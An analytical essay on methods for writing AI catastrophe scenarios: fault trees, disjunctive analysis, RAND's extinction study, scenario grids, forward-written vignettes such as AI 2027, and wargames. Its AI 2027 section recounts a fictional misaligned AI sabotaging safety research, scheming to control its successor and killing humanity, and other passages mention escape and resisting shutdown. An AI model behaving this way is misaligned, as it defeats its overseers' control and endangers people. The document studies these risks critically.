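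Most of the detail is in the tree's lower layers. Somebody could make a seed AI by copying a human brain in software or by designing something new, and several of the lists end with a catch-all such as "other novel design". For safe goals, the tree combines three kinds of attempt with five kinds of failure and two periods in which each could occur, giving 30 endpoints. One is a hardware glitch that ruins a sound safety measure while the AI is improving itself. This would make a weak film plot, but the tree includes it because the analyst worked through every combination.

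Sometimes nobody knows whether a gate should be an "and" or an "or". For example, developers could build safety measures into the seed AI before launch or correct the AI while it improves. If either would be enough, a catastrophe requires both to fail, and the gate is an "and". If safety requires both, one failure is enough for a catastrophe, and the gate is an "or". Barrett and Baum mark these gates "AND/OR?" and suggest considering each possibility, whereas a novelist would choose one without noticing.

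It is easy to draw the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if nobody contains the resulting superintelligence, but in the next sentence they say that the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. The second version seems right, because with an "or" gate, a securely contained superintelligence would count as a containment failure.

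The more serious problem is usually the choice of disaster. Barrett and Baum chose this type of scenario partly because it had received so much scholarly and popular attention, and their top event is close to the plot of *Colossus*. Their catch-alls are all below that event, so none of them covers gradual disempowerment or a war between countries. They also assume that losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe for humanity, though they admit this is disputable. A writer can reduce this problem by drawing several trees, each with a different disaster at the top.

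The tree has no probabilities either. It shows where a review board for risky research could intervene, but not how much it would help. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, still finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as which safeguards to prioritize.

### Disjunctive analysis

Most of the six conditions could come about in more than one way, and disjunctive analysis lists the alternatives for each. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster that needs several conditions together is never more probable than the least probable of them, while a disaster that any one of them can cause is at least as probable as the most probable.

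The analyst breaks an existing scenario into the conditions it requires. She then lists other ways each condition could be met and notes which of them could happen together. She can combine these into scenarios that nobody has written yet.

The researcher Kaj Sotala did this for the standard takeover story. Sotala (2018) writes in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that most discussion had assumed that a research group builds a generally intelligent AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He accepts that this could happen but warns against focusing on it too much. His chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* lists alternatives for how great an advantage the AI needs, when it might turn against people, how it becomes dangerously capable, how it comes to act on its own, and how many AIs there are.

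The size of the advantage probably matters most. An AI with a *decisive* strategic advantage could dominate the world completely. Sotala argues that a *major* strategic advantage, enough to cause a catastrophe for human society, would already be dangerous. A system that could black out a continent might kill millions of people, even if it would lose a war against any large country. A scenario based on a major advantage therefore doesn't need superintelligence, which was the starting point of Barrett and Baum's tree.

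The scenario also needs a system that acts outside its makers' control, and escape is only one way that could happen. A thief could copy the system, or its makers could connect it to customers' computers because customers pay for that. The last possibility is the least exciting and the closest to ordinary business.

Alternative scenarios can overlap. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage, and points out that an AI that had slowly acquired great power might later find a way to make itself much more powerful. Adding up the probabilities of the four as if they were mutually exclusive counts such futures twice.

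People who use this method tend to treat a longer list as evidence that the catastrophe is more probable. But dividing "it escapes" into five kinds of escape lengthens the list without changing the probability. The conditions also still come from the original scenario, so an analyst who finds many ways for an AI to leave a laboratory is still writing only about an AI that leaves a laboratory.

### What fails, how it spreads and why nobody stops it

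*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes a classification that starts with a critical system, anything from the cells of the body to the food supply, whose failure would make it much harder for humanity to survive in its present form. The analyst then asks how the failure could spread to most of the world and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. In an asteroid scenario, for instance, the food supply fails for lack of sunlight, dust in the atmosphere spreads the harm, and people fail to prevent the impact because they lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

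The same three questions work for AI. Suppose that AI agents maintain the control software for electricity grids in many countries. The critical system is the power supply. A faulty update could spread because the grids share a supplier, and containment could fail because the operators have dismissed the engineers who knew how to run a grid by hand. The writer can outline this failure without deciding whether the AI is hostile, and needs to add hostility only if one of the steps depends on it.

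Avin and colleagues use the classification mainly to find what different disasters have in common. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them. Similarly, a writer whose scenario includes a long blackout can learn what happens next from people who study blackouts, even if they know nothing about AI.

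The question about prevention is probably the most useful one for her, because the answers are undramatic. A government spends too little on monitoring animal diseases, or a laboratory has too few staff. In Japan, before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. But Avin and colleagues included only the critical systems and the ways of spreading in their table, because adding prevention would have split each scenario into many smaller ones.

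Avin and colleagues filled their classification with eight scenarios, chosen partly for their familiarity. The only AI scenario among them is "weaponised artificial intelligence". People usually fill a classification with what they already know, so an empty cell may mean either that nothing can go wrong there or that nobody has looked. Avin and colleagues hope that the empty areas will guide research towards unknown risks, but they concede that even a complete search would not rule out surprises.

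### RAND's report on extinction

RAND, where Kahn and his colleagues wrote their nuclear scenarios, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The report works back from a single end state, the death of every human being. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They took three means of killing people, worked out what extinction by each would require, and asked whether an AI could meet those requirements, but not whether it would try.

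| Means | What extinction would require | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | More than the 12,000 or so existing warheads could do | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | A combination that kills nearly everyone it infects, worldwide release, and a way to reach isolated survivors | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out |
| Geoengineering | A few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, produced without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

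The findings on pathogens and geoengineering are less reassuring than the nuclear one. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Extinction would then depend on what happens to communities that cut themselves off, which a film about a plague could easily leave out. For geoengineering, the mass of gas needed is smaller than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's team calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

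The team concluded from the three cases that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. A writer can check any extinction plot against this list. The robots of *R.U.R.* fall short on the last item, because they discover too late that they can't make more robots.

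However, the list is less general than it looks. It includes a deliberate objective because of the three means of extinction the team picked, and other means may not require one. An AI that hunted down isolated villages with a series of pathogens would have to be aiming at extinction, and Vermeer even calls his hypothetical AI "superevil". But Critch's automated firms use up the oxygen without aiming to kill anyone.

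The Existential Risk Observatory similarly objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to these three fields. This is true, although readers pointed out that the reply named no other method itself.

Its objection to the end state is stronger. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The German army was already in the Netherlands, so the small number of deaths doesn't mean that the attacker needed few capabilities. But the example does show that what an AI needs for takeover differs from what it needs for extinction.

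RAND has since worked with a very different end state. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux discusses a model of how people could lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own aims. He built it with Alvin Moon, a mathematician who had also worked on the extinction report. The danger point is a threshold beyond which AI has shaped all the options people choose from. Reaching it requires no plan to kill anyone, and the AI can rely on human maintainers throughout. Anyone who works backwards should therefore try at least two end states, because the first one they think of may well come from films.

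### A grid of 108 combinations

A writer who wants to see many scenarios side by side can build a grid. She chooses a few dimensions, lists the possible values of each, and considers every combination. Here is a small example:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of systems | One; many |
| Who acts | AI against people's wishes; people with obedient AI; nobody in particular |
| Speed of the harm | Days; months; years |
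| Visibility | People can see that something is going badly wrong; they can't see it until it is over |
| Ending | Extinction; people survive but permanently lose control; mass death, then recovery |

"Nobody in particular" means every person and system does an ordinary job, and the harm comes from the combination. The grid has 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 108 cells. The film uprising is one of them, with many systems acting against people's wishes, within days, in plain view, until humanity is extinct. The cells aren't equally probable, so the count doesn't give the uprising a probability of 1 in 108.

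The next step is to strike out combinations that make no sense. Extinction that takes years can't stay invisible until it is over, since people still alive would see others dying. That removes six cells, one for each combination of the number of systems and who acts. Four more cells combine "nobody in particular", "days" and "permanently lose control". An accident can kill people within days, but if nobody seizes control, people can lose it for good only by giving it away, which takes longer. Since this is a judgement about causes and not a contradiction, the writer should mark these four "no known cause" and restore them if somebody finds a cause. Removing all ten leaves 98 cells.

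She should be careful about removing cells that look odd. Critch's flash war, for example, fits among the 18 cells that combine one system with "nobody in particular", because a single faulty monitoring system starts it. She therefore shouldn't remove all 18 on the assumption that this kind of harm needs many systems. She also shouldn't remove a cell because it resembles a film or seems improbable, since probability is considered at a later stage.

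Nobody can write 98 good scenarios. If the writer has time for six, she can require that every value appears at least once and that any two scenarios differ in at least three of the five dimensions. This selection meets both conditions:

| Systems | Who acts | Speed | Visible | Ending | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | AI | Days | Yes | Control lost | A chain of automation failures leaves influence-seeking systems in charge |
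| One | AI | Days | No | Extinction | A misaligned system waits until nobody can stop it |
| Many | Nobody | Years | No | Control lost | Gradual disempowerment |
| One | People | Months | Yes | Control lost | A small group uses obedient AI to set up a permanent dictatorship |
| One | Nobody | Days | Yes | Recovery | A false alarm starts a nuclear war |
| Many | Nobody | Months | Yes | Extinction | Automated firms use up what people need, in Critch's fastest version |

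Everybody dies in Critch's flash war, but RAND's finding on nuclear weapons is a reason to put the false alarm under recovery.

The writer should also record why she dropped each of the other cells. She dropped the film uprising because it differs from the chain of automation failures only in its ending. That is a better reason than "too much like a film", and a critic can check it. But it depends on the order in which she picked the scenarios. If she had picked the uprising first, the rule would have excluded three of the six scenarios in the table. Other cells pass the test, and she dropped them only for lack of time. One of them combines many systems, people in charge, harm over years, full visibility and an eventual recovery. It could describe a long war between countries with AI weapons. She should record "no time" as the reason for dropping it, so that nobody later assumes she thought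 the war was unlikely.

### What the analyst brings to the method

The dimensions of this grid are almost the same as the columns of the table that compared the film plots, so the writer took her questions from films, even though she then listed every possible answer. The grid has no dimension for the means of harm, so a pathogen attack and the dictatorship can differ only in their ending, although they have hardly any causes in common. By the rule above, the writer would drop the pathogen attack as a near-duplicate. To look for missing dimensions, she can ask people who don't work on AI, such as an engineer who runs a power station or an official who plans for epidemics, what they would want to know.

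At ten minutes per cell, a grid of 108 cells takes 18 hours. Adding two dimensions with three values each brings the total to 972 cells and about four working weeks, and ten minutes is barely enough to title a cell. Large grids therefore tend to produce labels without causes. It is probably better to keep the grid small and then draw a fault tree for each chosen cell, with that cell's ending at the top. If the writer can't fill in the layers of causes below it, she hasn't found a failure path.

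Barrett and Baum don't test whether people who use such methods find more failure paths, or better ones, than people who simply brainstorm, and neither do Avin and colleagues. Their case for structure is reasonable, but the advantage remains an assumption. Researchers could test it with an experiment much like the one proposed for *Colossus*, giving one group an empty grid and the other a blank page. Assessors would count the distinct paths. They would also check whether each step had a cause, because a grid can make a list longer without adding anything that could happen.

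Any fault tree will miss some paths. A branch labelled "other" can remind readers that the list is incomplete, but nobody can fill in the causes beneath it.

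## Writing one scenario forward in time, and playing it out with people

A fault tree can show that a catastrophe requires five events, but not whether they could happen in a believable order or what everybody else would be doing in the meantime. For example, somebody who notices the second event might prevent the third. A writer can check both by starting from the present and working forwards.

### One year at a time

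Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) describes roughly how to write a scenario forward in time. The writer makes up a history of the coming year, as realistic as she can. She then treats that year as if it had happened and writes the next one, and so on, without deciding beforehand how the story will end.

Suppose she does this for the AI agents that maintain electricity grids. In the first year, the grid companies let the agents install routine updates. In the second, a faulty update blacks out a city for a day. She now has to ask what people usually do after a blackout. Regulators would investigate, and they might require every company to keep engineers who can run the grid by hand. That rule would make a blackout across the whole continent less likely, so she can continue towards one only if she finds a good reason why the rule would fail or lapse. If she had started from the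 continental blackout and worked backwards, she would probably have made the city's blackout a warning that everybody ignores.

Kokotajlo argues for the method on the grounds that "Most stories are written backwards." Their writers know the ending and arrange events to reach it. In *I, Robot*, the humans have to win, so VIKI has a core that a detective can reach. Nobody arranges real events to entertain an audience or prove a point. A writer who hasn't chosen an ending has no reason to give the machine a convenient weakness or make the government incompetent when the plot needs it.

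This removes one cause of film-like plots but doesn't make her impartial. She usually has a fair idea of what she expects, which affects what seems likely to her at each step. Kokotajlo planned to continue until his story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", and all three endings he named are dramatic.

A writer who always chooses the most likely next step can also miss the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the government leaves AI companies alone next year and a 40 percent chance that it steps in. If it leaves them alone, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete story has a probability of 20 percent. If it steps in, one continuation has a probability of 90 percent, so that story has a probability of 36 percent. The writer would choose the 60 percent branch and end up with one of the 20 percent stories.

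A writer who follows the method strictly may never reach a catastrophe. If she thinks a catastrophe has a 10 percent probability, the most likely next year will nearly always be one without it. Her story will also have too few major surprises. If each quarter has a 5 percent chance of one, there is about a 64 percent chance of at least one in five years, but the most likely version of each quarter has none. She can deal with both problems by choosing a less likely branch at one or two points, as long as she marks where.

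### Stories for other people to criticize

Kokotajlo wrote his story for a 2021 workshop organized by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Under the plan in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, participants would write plausible future histories, or vignettes, criticize the implausible parts of each other's, then revise and repeat. The workshop ran on a Friday and a Saturday so that people could come whether they considered it work or play.

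The announcement gave examples of useful criticism, such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" A writer whose scenario had twenty nations promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI would have to explain why and how they did so. A reader criticizing *Colossus* in this way would ask why a government handed its missiles to a computer without keeping a way to take them back.

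AI Impacts hoped its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) would show whether abstract views about the future, including proposals for a safe outcome as well as extinction scenarios, have a plausible concrete version. It also hoped that a large collection of stories would reduce bias by covering the range of possible futures. This can work only if the writers differ enough to cover different parts of that range. Criticism improves existing stories but doesn't supply the missing ones. And a writer usually answers a criticism by adding an explanation, which makes the story more convincing even though each added detail makes it less probable.

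In his vignette *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo says that at numerous points he found his story implausible but couldn't think of anything better and moved on. He fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly. He wrote that anyone who later held this against him should produce a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

The story proved more accurate than Kokotajlo expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treats it as largely right but lists some errors. He had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI first beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, lists $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step in writing among his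 successes. He predicted both more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

None of these judges is neutral. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. It would be fairer to grade every vignette from the workshop, because people tend to remember the one that turned out well. The story's successes are also weak evidence about catastrophe scenarios, because it ended in 2026. In an introduction to *AI 2027*, reposted by a forum user, Manuel, Kokotajlo says he had meant to continue to human-level AI and beyond but "chickened out".

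### AI 2027

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and does continue to the end. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI in the meantime, wrote its content with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project, and the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They wrote one period at a time, starting with the one up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped all of it and started again. More than 100 people gave them feedback, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

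Five research supplements support the story. They cover timelines, the speed of later progress, computing power, security and the goals AI systems might develop. The timelines forecast starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of coding task AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. The forecasters extended this trend, then allowed for the gap between METR's test tasks and real work. For later progress, they estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time because AI would be doing part of the research. For example, a step that would take humans four years would take one year if AI made the work four times faster.

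The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal its model Agent-2. By March, Agent-2's successor, Agent-3, writes code better than any human, and in September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is also better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 is misaligned. During training, OpenBrain rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks but could check its honesty in only a few areas, so it cares about succeeding and treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. It secretly plans to make the next model loyal to itself.

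OpenBrain catches it when Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and they get better at some of their safety research, as if they had been using part of their intelligence to sabotage the work. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, and the public is furious. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to go on using Agent-4, and the story then splits.

| Time | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
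|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down |
| Rest of 2027 | Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which serves Agent-4 and wins the trust of officials | OpenBrain builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and gets its American rivals' computing power |
| 2028 | Agent-5 manages the economy and a military build-up | OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence by April, and the United States and China agree a treaty |
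| 2029 | A sham treaty puts one misaligned AI in charge of both countries | Most people are rich, and a tiny group controls the AI |
| 2030 | The AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | AI helps to overthrow the Chinese government without bloodshed |

AI 2027 says its authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular ending. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In a note, the AI Futures Project says the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. That ending was therefore partly written backward from a chosen outcome, and readers shouldn't give it the same weight as a forecast.

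It isn't a recommendation either. The authors think the committee is right to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in either ending. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has superintelligence six months after the vote, and the American president has decided to race China for it. Larsen has since argued for a different plan, described in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

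### How drama gets back in

In several places, the AI Futures Project avoided a film plot by asking what the AI would gain. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its datacentre, as misaligned AIs often do in takeover stories. The project thinks escape is possible but not the most likely course, because the AI would lose a lot if anyone noticed and is about to design its own successor anyway. In the race ending, the project explains, Agent-5 only does "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying" rather than hypnotizing people with clever arguments, because the project wasn't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country. The AI waits until it can't lose, and most people die within hours, without a war between humans and machines.

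But the forward method only constrains the order in which a writer makes things up. She still has to choose whose story to tell, and *AI 2027* has a small cast of one American company, one Chinese rival and one line of models. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complains that the arms race with the Chinese company is the "primary driving plot and conflict". In its view, this tells readers that it matters very much who builds superintelligence first. It also argues that the story favours OpenAI and America.

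*AI 2027* says it invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and it doesn't present OpenBrain's victory as good news, since in the race ending it leads to extinction. But the small cast does affect the plot. Because every American competitor is three to nine months behind, ten people on one committee can decide the future. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind, because several companies now seemed to be competing for the lead. A committee at one of these three companies could still vote to slow down, but its vote would decide much less.

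The pace is dramatic too. AI goes from writing code better than any human in March 2027 to outperforming the best humans at every mental task in December. AI 2027 presents this as roughly a median guess and treats it as plausible that progress over 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster. At the slowest of these speeds, the events of that year would take five years. Voters would get a chance to replace the government, and new companies and laws might appear. The story would then need different scenes and quite possibly a different ending.

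AI 2027 is most dramatic at its branch point, where two committee members' votes make the difference between extinction and a rich, peaceful world. The vote happens only because OpenBrain catches Agent-4 scheming. In a note, AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming, in which case there would be no leak and no vote. The scene is still a reasonable one to include, because Kahn wanted scenarios to show what each actor could do to prevent the outcome. But readers may come to expect a moment when people see the danger and can choose, as there usually is in a film.

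### Is it a thriller?

The Star's newspaper column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls the scenario essentially a piece of rigorously researched science fiction. Inference Magazine's review *AI 2027* suggests that people can read the scenario either as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction that tries to convert them to its authors' "millenarian thought", and recommends reading it both ways.

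AI 2027 says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Its authors wanted predictions concrete enough for people to check and dispute. They also say they aren't trying to bring about what they describe, and hope it doesn't happen. This is a good defence of the detail, but a weaker one of the style. A forecast doesn't need the president to nod when company leaders ask why America should stop while it is winning. The boring supplements contain most of the argument, but far more people probably read the story. Still, the fact that Alexander tells it well is no reason to reject the argument.

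The claim that they had no ending in mind is believable, but it proves less than it seems to, because the authors had all thought about AI risk for years and shared many assumptions about it. If each of them finds a certain kind of misalignment plausible, the story can reach extinction through a series of honest judgements without anybody steering it there. People with different assumptions would have judged the steps differently. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a sceptic, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself.

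Detail can also hide uncertainty. AI 2027 specifies that 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, that OpenBrain's net approval is −35 percent, and what kind of contract OpenBrain has with the Department of Defense. A reader may easily assume that the authors know more than they do. In a note on the contract, they say they are "not at all confident" that it is the most likely arrangement and that they chose it to be specific.

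In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes writing a specific scenario as a trade-off. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. He and his co-authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen, and they added boxes to the text to mark where their uncertainty grows. They call their forecasts up to the end of 2026 substantially better grounded than the rest, and compare forecasting the last part to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

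The date in the title has probably caused the most confusion. AI 2027 is set in that year because it was roughly the authors' mode, the single most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one even if its probability is only 15 percent. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than any human was 2030, three years later than in the story. AI 2027 explained the difference between mode and median in a footnote from the start, but the authors added a warning to the main page only in November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings". By then they had also changed their timelines model, which pushed the median back by a year and a half.

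In *About Us*, AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Alternative scenarios address the problem better than footnotes do, because a second, equally detailed story shows readers that the first is only one possibility.

### What the early predictions can show

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and found that progress on the quantities it could measure had gone at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a year of real progress covers about eight months of the story. Stretching the story to match from April 2025 onwards moves superhuman coding from March 2027 to about March 2028, and superintelligence from December 2027 to about May 2029.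 This assumes that progress continues at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and nobody knows whether it will.

The average combines quite different results. For mid-2025, the scenario predicted scores of 65 percent on OSWorld, which tests basic computer tasks, and 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software. A commenter on the Gyges critique notes that the best OSWorld result had reached 60 percent by 4 August, while a leading model with minimal extra software scored a little over 67 percent on SWE-bench.

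The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17 percent, mostly because the AI Futures Project now says its estimate for early 2025 was too high. The project wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It now says the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of the year, so a comparison with the old estimate shows very little progress, even if AI really did become more useful. In a later discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the prediction, and further ahead than at the time of the grading.

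Sixty-five percent is a respectable result for such specific predictions, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the AI kills everyone in 2030, because the early and late parts of the story rest on different reasoning. The 2025 and 2026 sections largely extend existing trends. The race ending also requires three things about which a company's revenue in 2025 is weak evidence: that AI speeds up research about fiftyfold, that training produces goals hostile to human control, and that the people in charge keep trusting the system.

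People who agree about the early numbers can still disagree about what follows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. But someone can also expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about it. According to Epoch, this disagreement over benchmarks is a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, which has longer timelines.

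Suppose someone gives a 10 percent probability to fast benchmark progress that leads to a takeover, 50 percent to equally fast progress that doesn't, and 40 percent to slower progress. She then sees results that had a 60 percent chance under either fast hypothesis and a 30 percent chance under the slow one. In 1,000 possible worlds, these results appear in 60 that lead to a takeover, 300 with fast progress and no takeover, and 120 with slow progress. A takeover follows in 60 of those 480 worlds, so her probability of one rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. The results are evidence of fast progress, but a takeover is still only one fifth as likely as fast progress without one.

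Some of the story's most important claims are also very hard to grade. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can tell whether "the model was aligned" is true until something goes seriously wrong. A model that hides its goals well would look aligned in 2026 in both endings.

By the same reasoning, wrong dates alone would not be enough to dismiss the scenario. If there is no superintelligence by Christmas 2027, the story's dates will have been wrong, but its authors thought a later date more likely than not, and the mechanism could still work in 2030 or 2035. Testing it would require looking for events on which the competing stories differ, such as whether AI that does most of the research at a company makes progress several times faster.

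### Letting other people make the moves

Someone who writes a scenario alone has to decide what everyone does. If she needs the race to continue, she has the president agree to continue it. In a role-play exercise, somebody else plays the president. That president may have promised voters something different, and may misunderstand the briefing or make a deal with China without the company's director present.

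*AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises, and its authors have since run more. Each exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The organizers chose this date because it is the last point in the story that they consider anything like a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

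Most games end with superintelligence. In some, governments are "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take over. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. The organizers say running the games has helped their thinking, and that the exercises and research forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI.

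The differences between the games are more informative than the similarities. Since the games start from the same position, the range of outcomes suggests that a lot depends on what people decide, or at least on what players decide. Most games produce superintelligence, but this is unsurprising because the organizers start them a few months before it arrives in their own story. The later games also don't provide independent support for *AI 2027*, because the early games influenced the story and the later ones take their starting position from it.

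Intelligence Rising, an older exercise about an AI race, began in 2018 as a free-form game, and its designers gave it firmer rules in 2019. Players represent the United States and China, or developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and try to build radically transformative AI. In a free-form game, a player can attempt anything and the organizer decides whether it works. Firmer rules make games easier to compare, but they also make players less likely to find a move the designers hadn't thought of.

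After 43 games over four years, the facilitators report that races between developers are destabilizing and that cooperation between countries does a lot to prevent catastrophe. Players often reach international agreements, which then come under strain. Cybersecurity matters a great deal, and an unexpected crisis can change the course of a game. These lessons sound reasonable, and *AI 2027* has several of the same elements. However, the facilitators drew them from watching a game they had designed as a race, so the players had no chance to show whether they would have started one.

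Films may also influence how people play. Whoever plays the AI knows HAL and Skynet, and the other players probably expect a betrayal, which is also more fun to play than four hours of honest work. Because the consequences aren't real, a player can invade Taiwan just to make something happen before time runs out. Like films, the format favours fast, visible crises over gradual disempowerment, which would be dull to play. There doesn't seem to be any study of how much films affect play, so this is only a suspicion.

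Organizers could reduce the problem with fairly little effort. They could give the AI player a written account of how the system was trained and ask her to use it to explain each move. They could let players pass, so nobody has to invent a crisis just to have something to do. They could also start some games without a race or a theft, and ask players afterwards where each idea came from. Recruiting players from other fields would also help, since people from AI companies and Washington may share assumptions that a power-station engineer doesn't.

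A writer can use the results without treating them as forecasts. If several groups independently try to steal the model, she should probably include a theft or explain why there isn't one. If her story depends on a committee that keeps using an AI despite evidence of sabotage, but every group in that position switches it off, she has to explain what her committee knows or wants that the players didn't.

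## Giving a detailed scenario a probability

A writer who has played her scenario out with other people can usually explain every step. She knows, for example, how thieves stole the model and why a committee kept using it. Readers find such a scenario convincing, but each explanation is one more thing that has to be true for the scenario to happen.

A conjunction, a claim that several things all happen, is never more probable than its least probable part. Hardly anyone disputes this rule, but people often break it when the parts fit together into a story.

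### Why detail convinces

Even professional forecasters can give a detailed scenario a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a survey of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. A group of 245 students at the University of British Columbia made the same mistake about a flood.

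| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

(These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

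Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. If Russia did invade Poland, a break in relations would be fairly likely, and this thought raises people's estimate that both will happen. Another of their questions supports the explanation. They asked students which was more probable, that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second. Only 29 percent made the mistake when the age belonged to an unrelated man, which kept the number of details the same but removed the link between age and heart attack.

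Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50 percent when the finding also said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. In the second *Terminator* film, Skynet attacks because its operators try to shut it down. This motive makes the attack easier to believe, although a scenario that includes it excludes every attack with a different motive.

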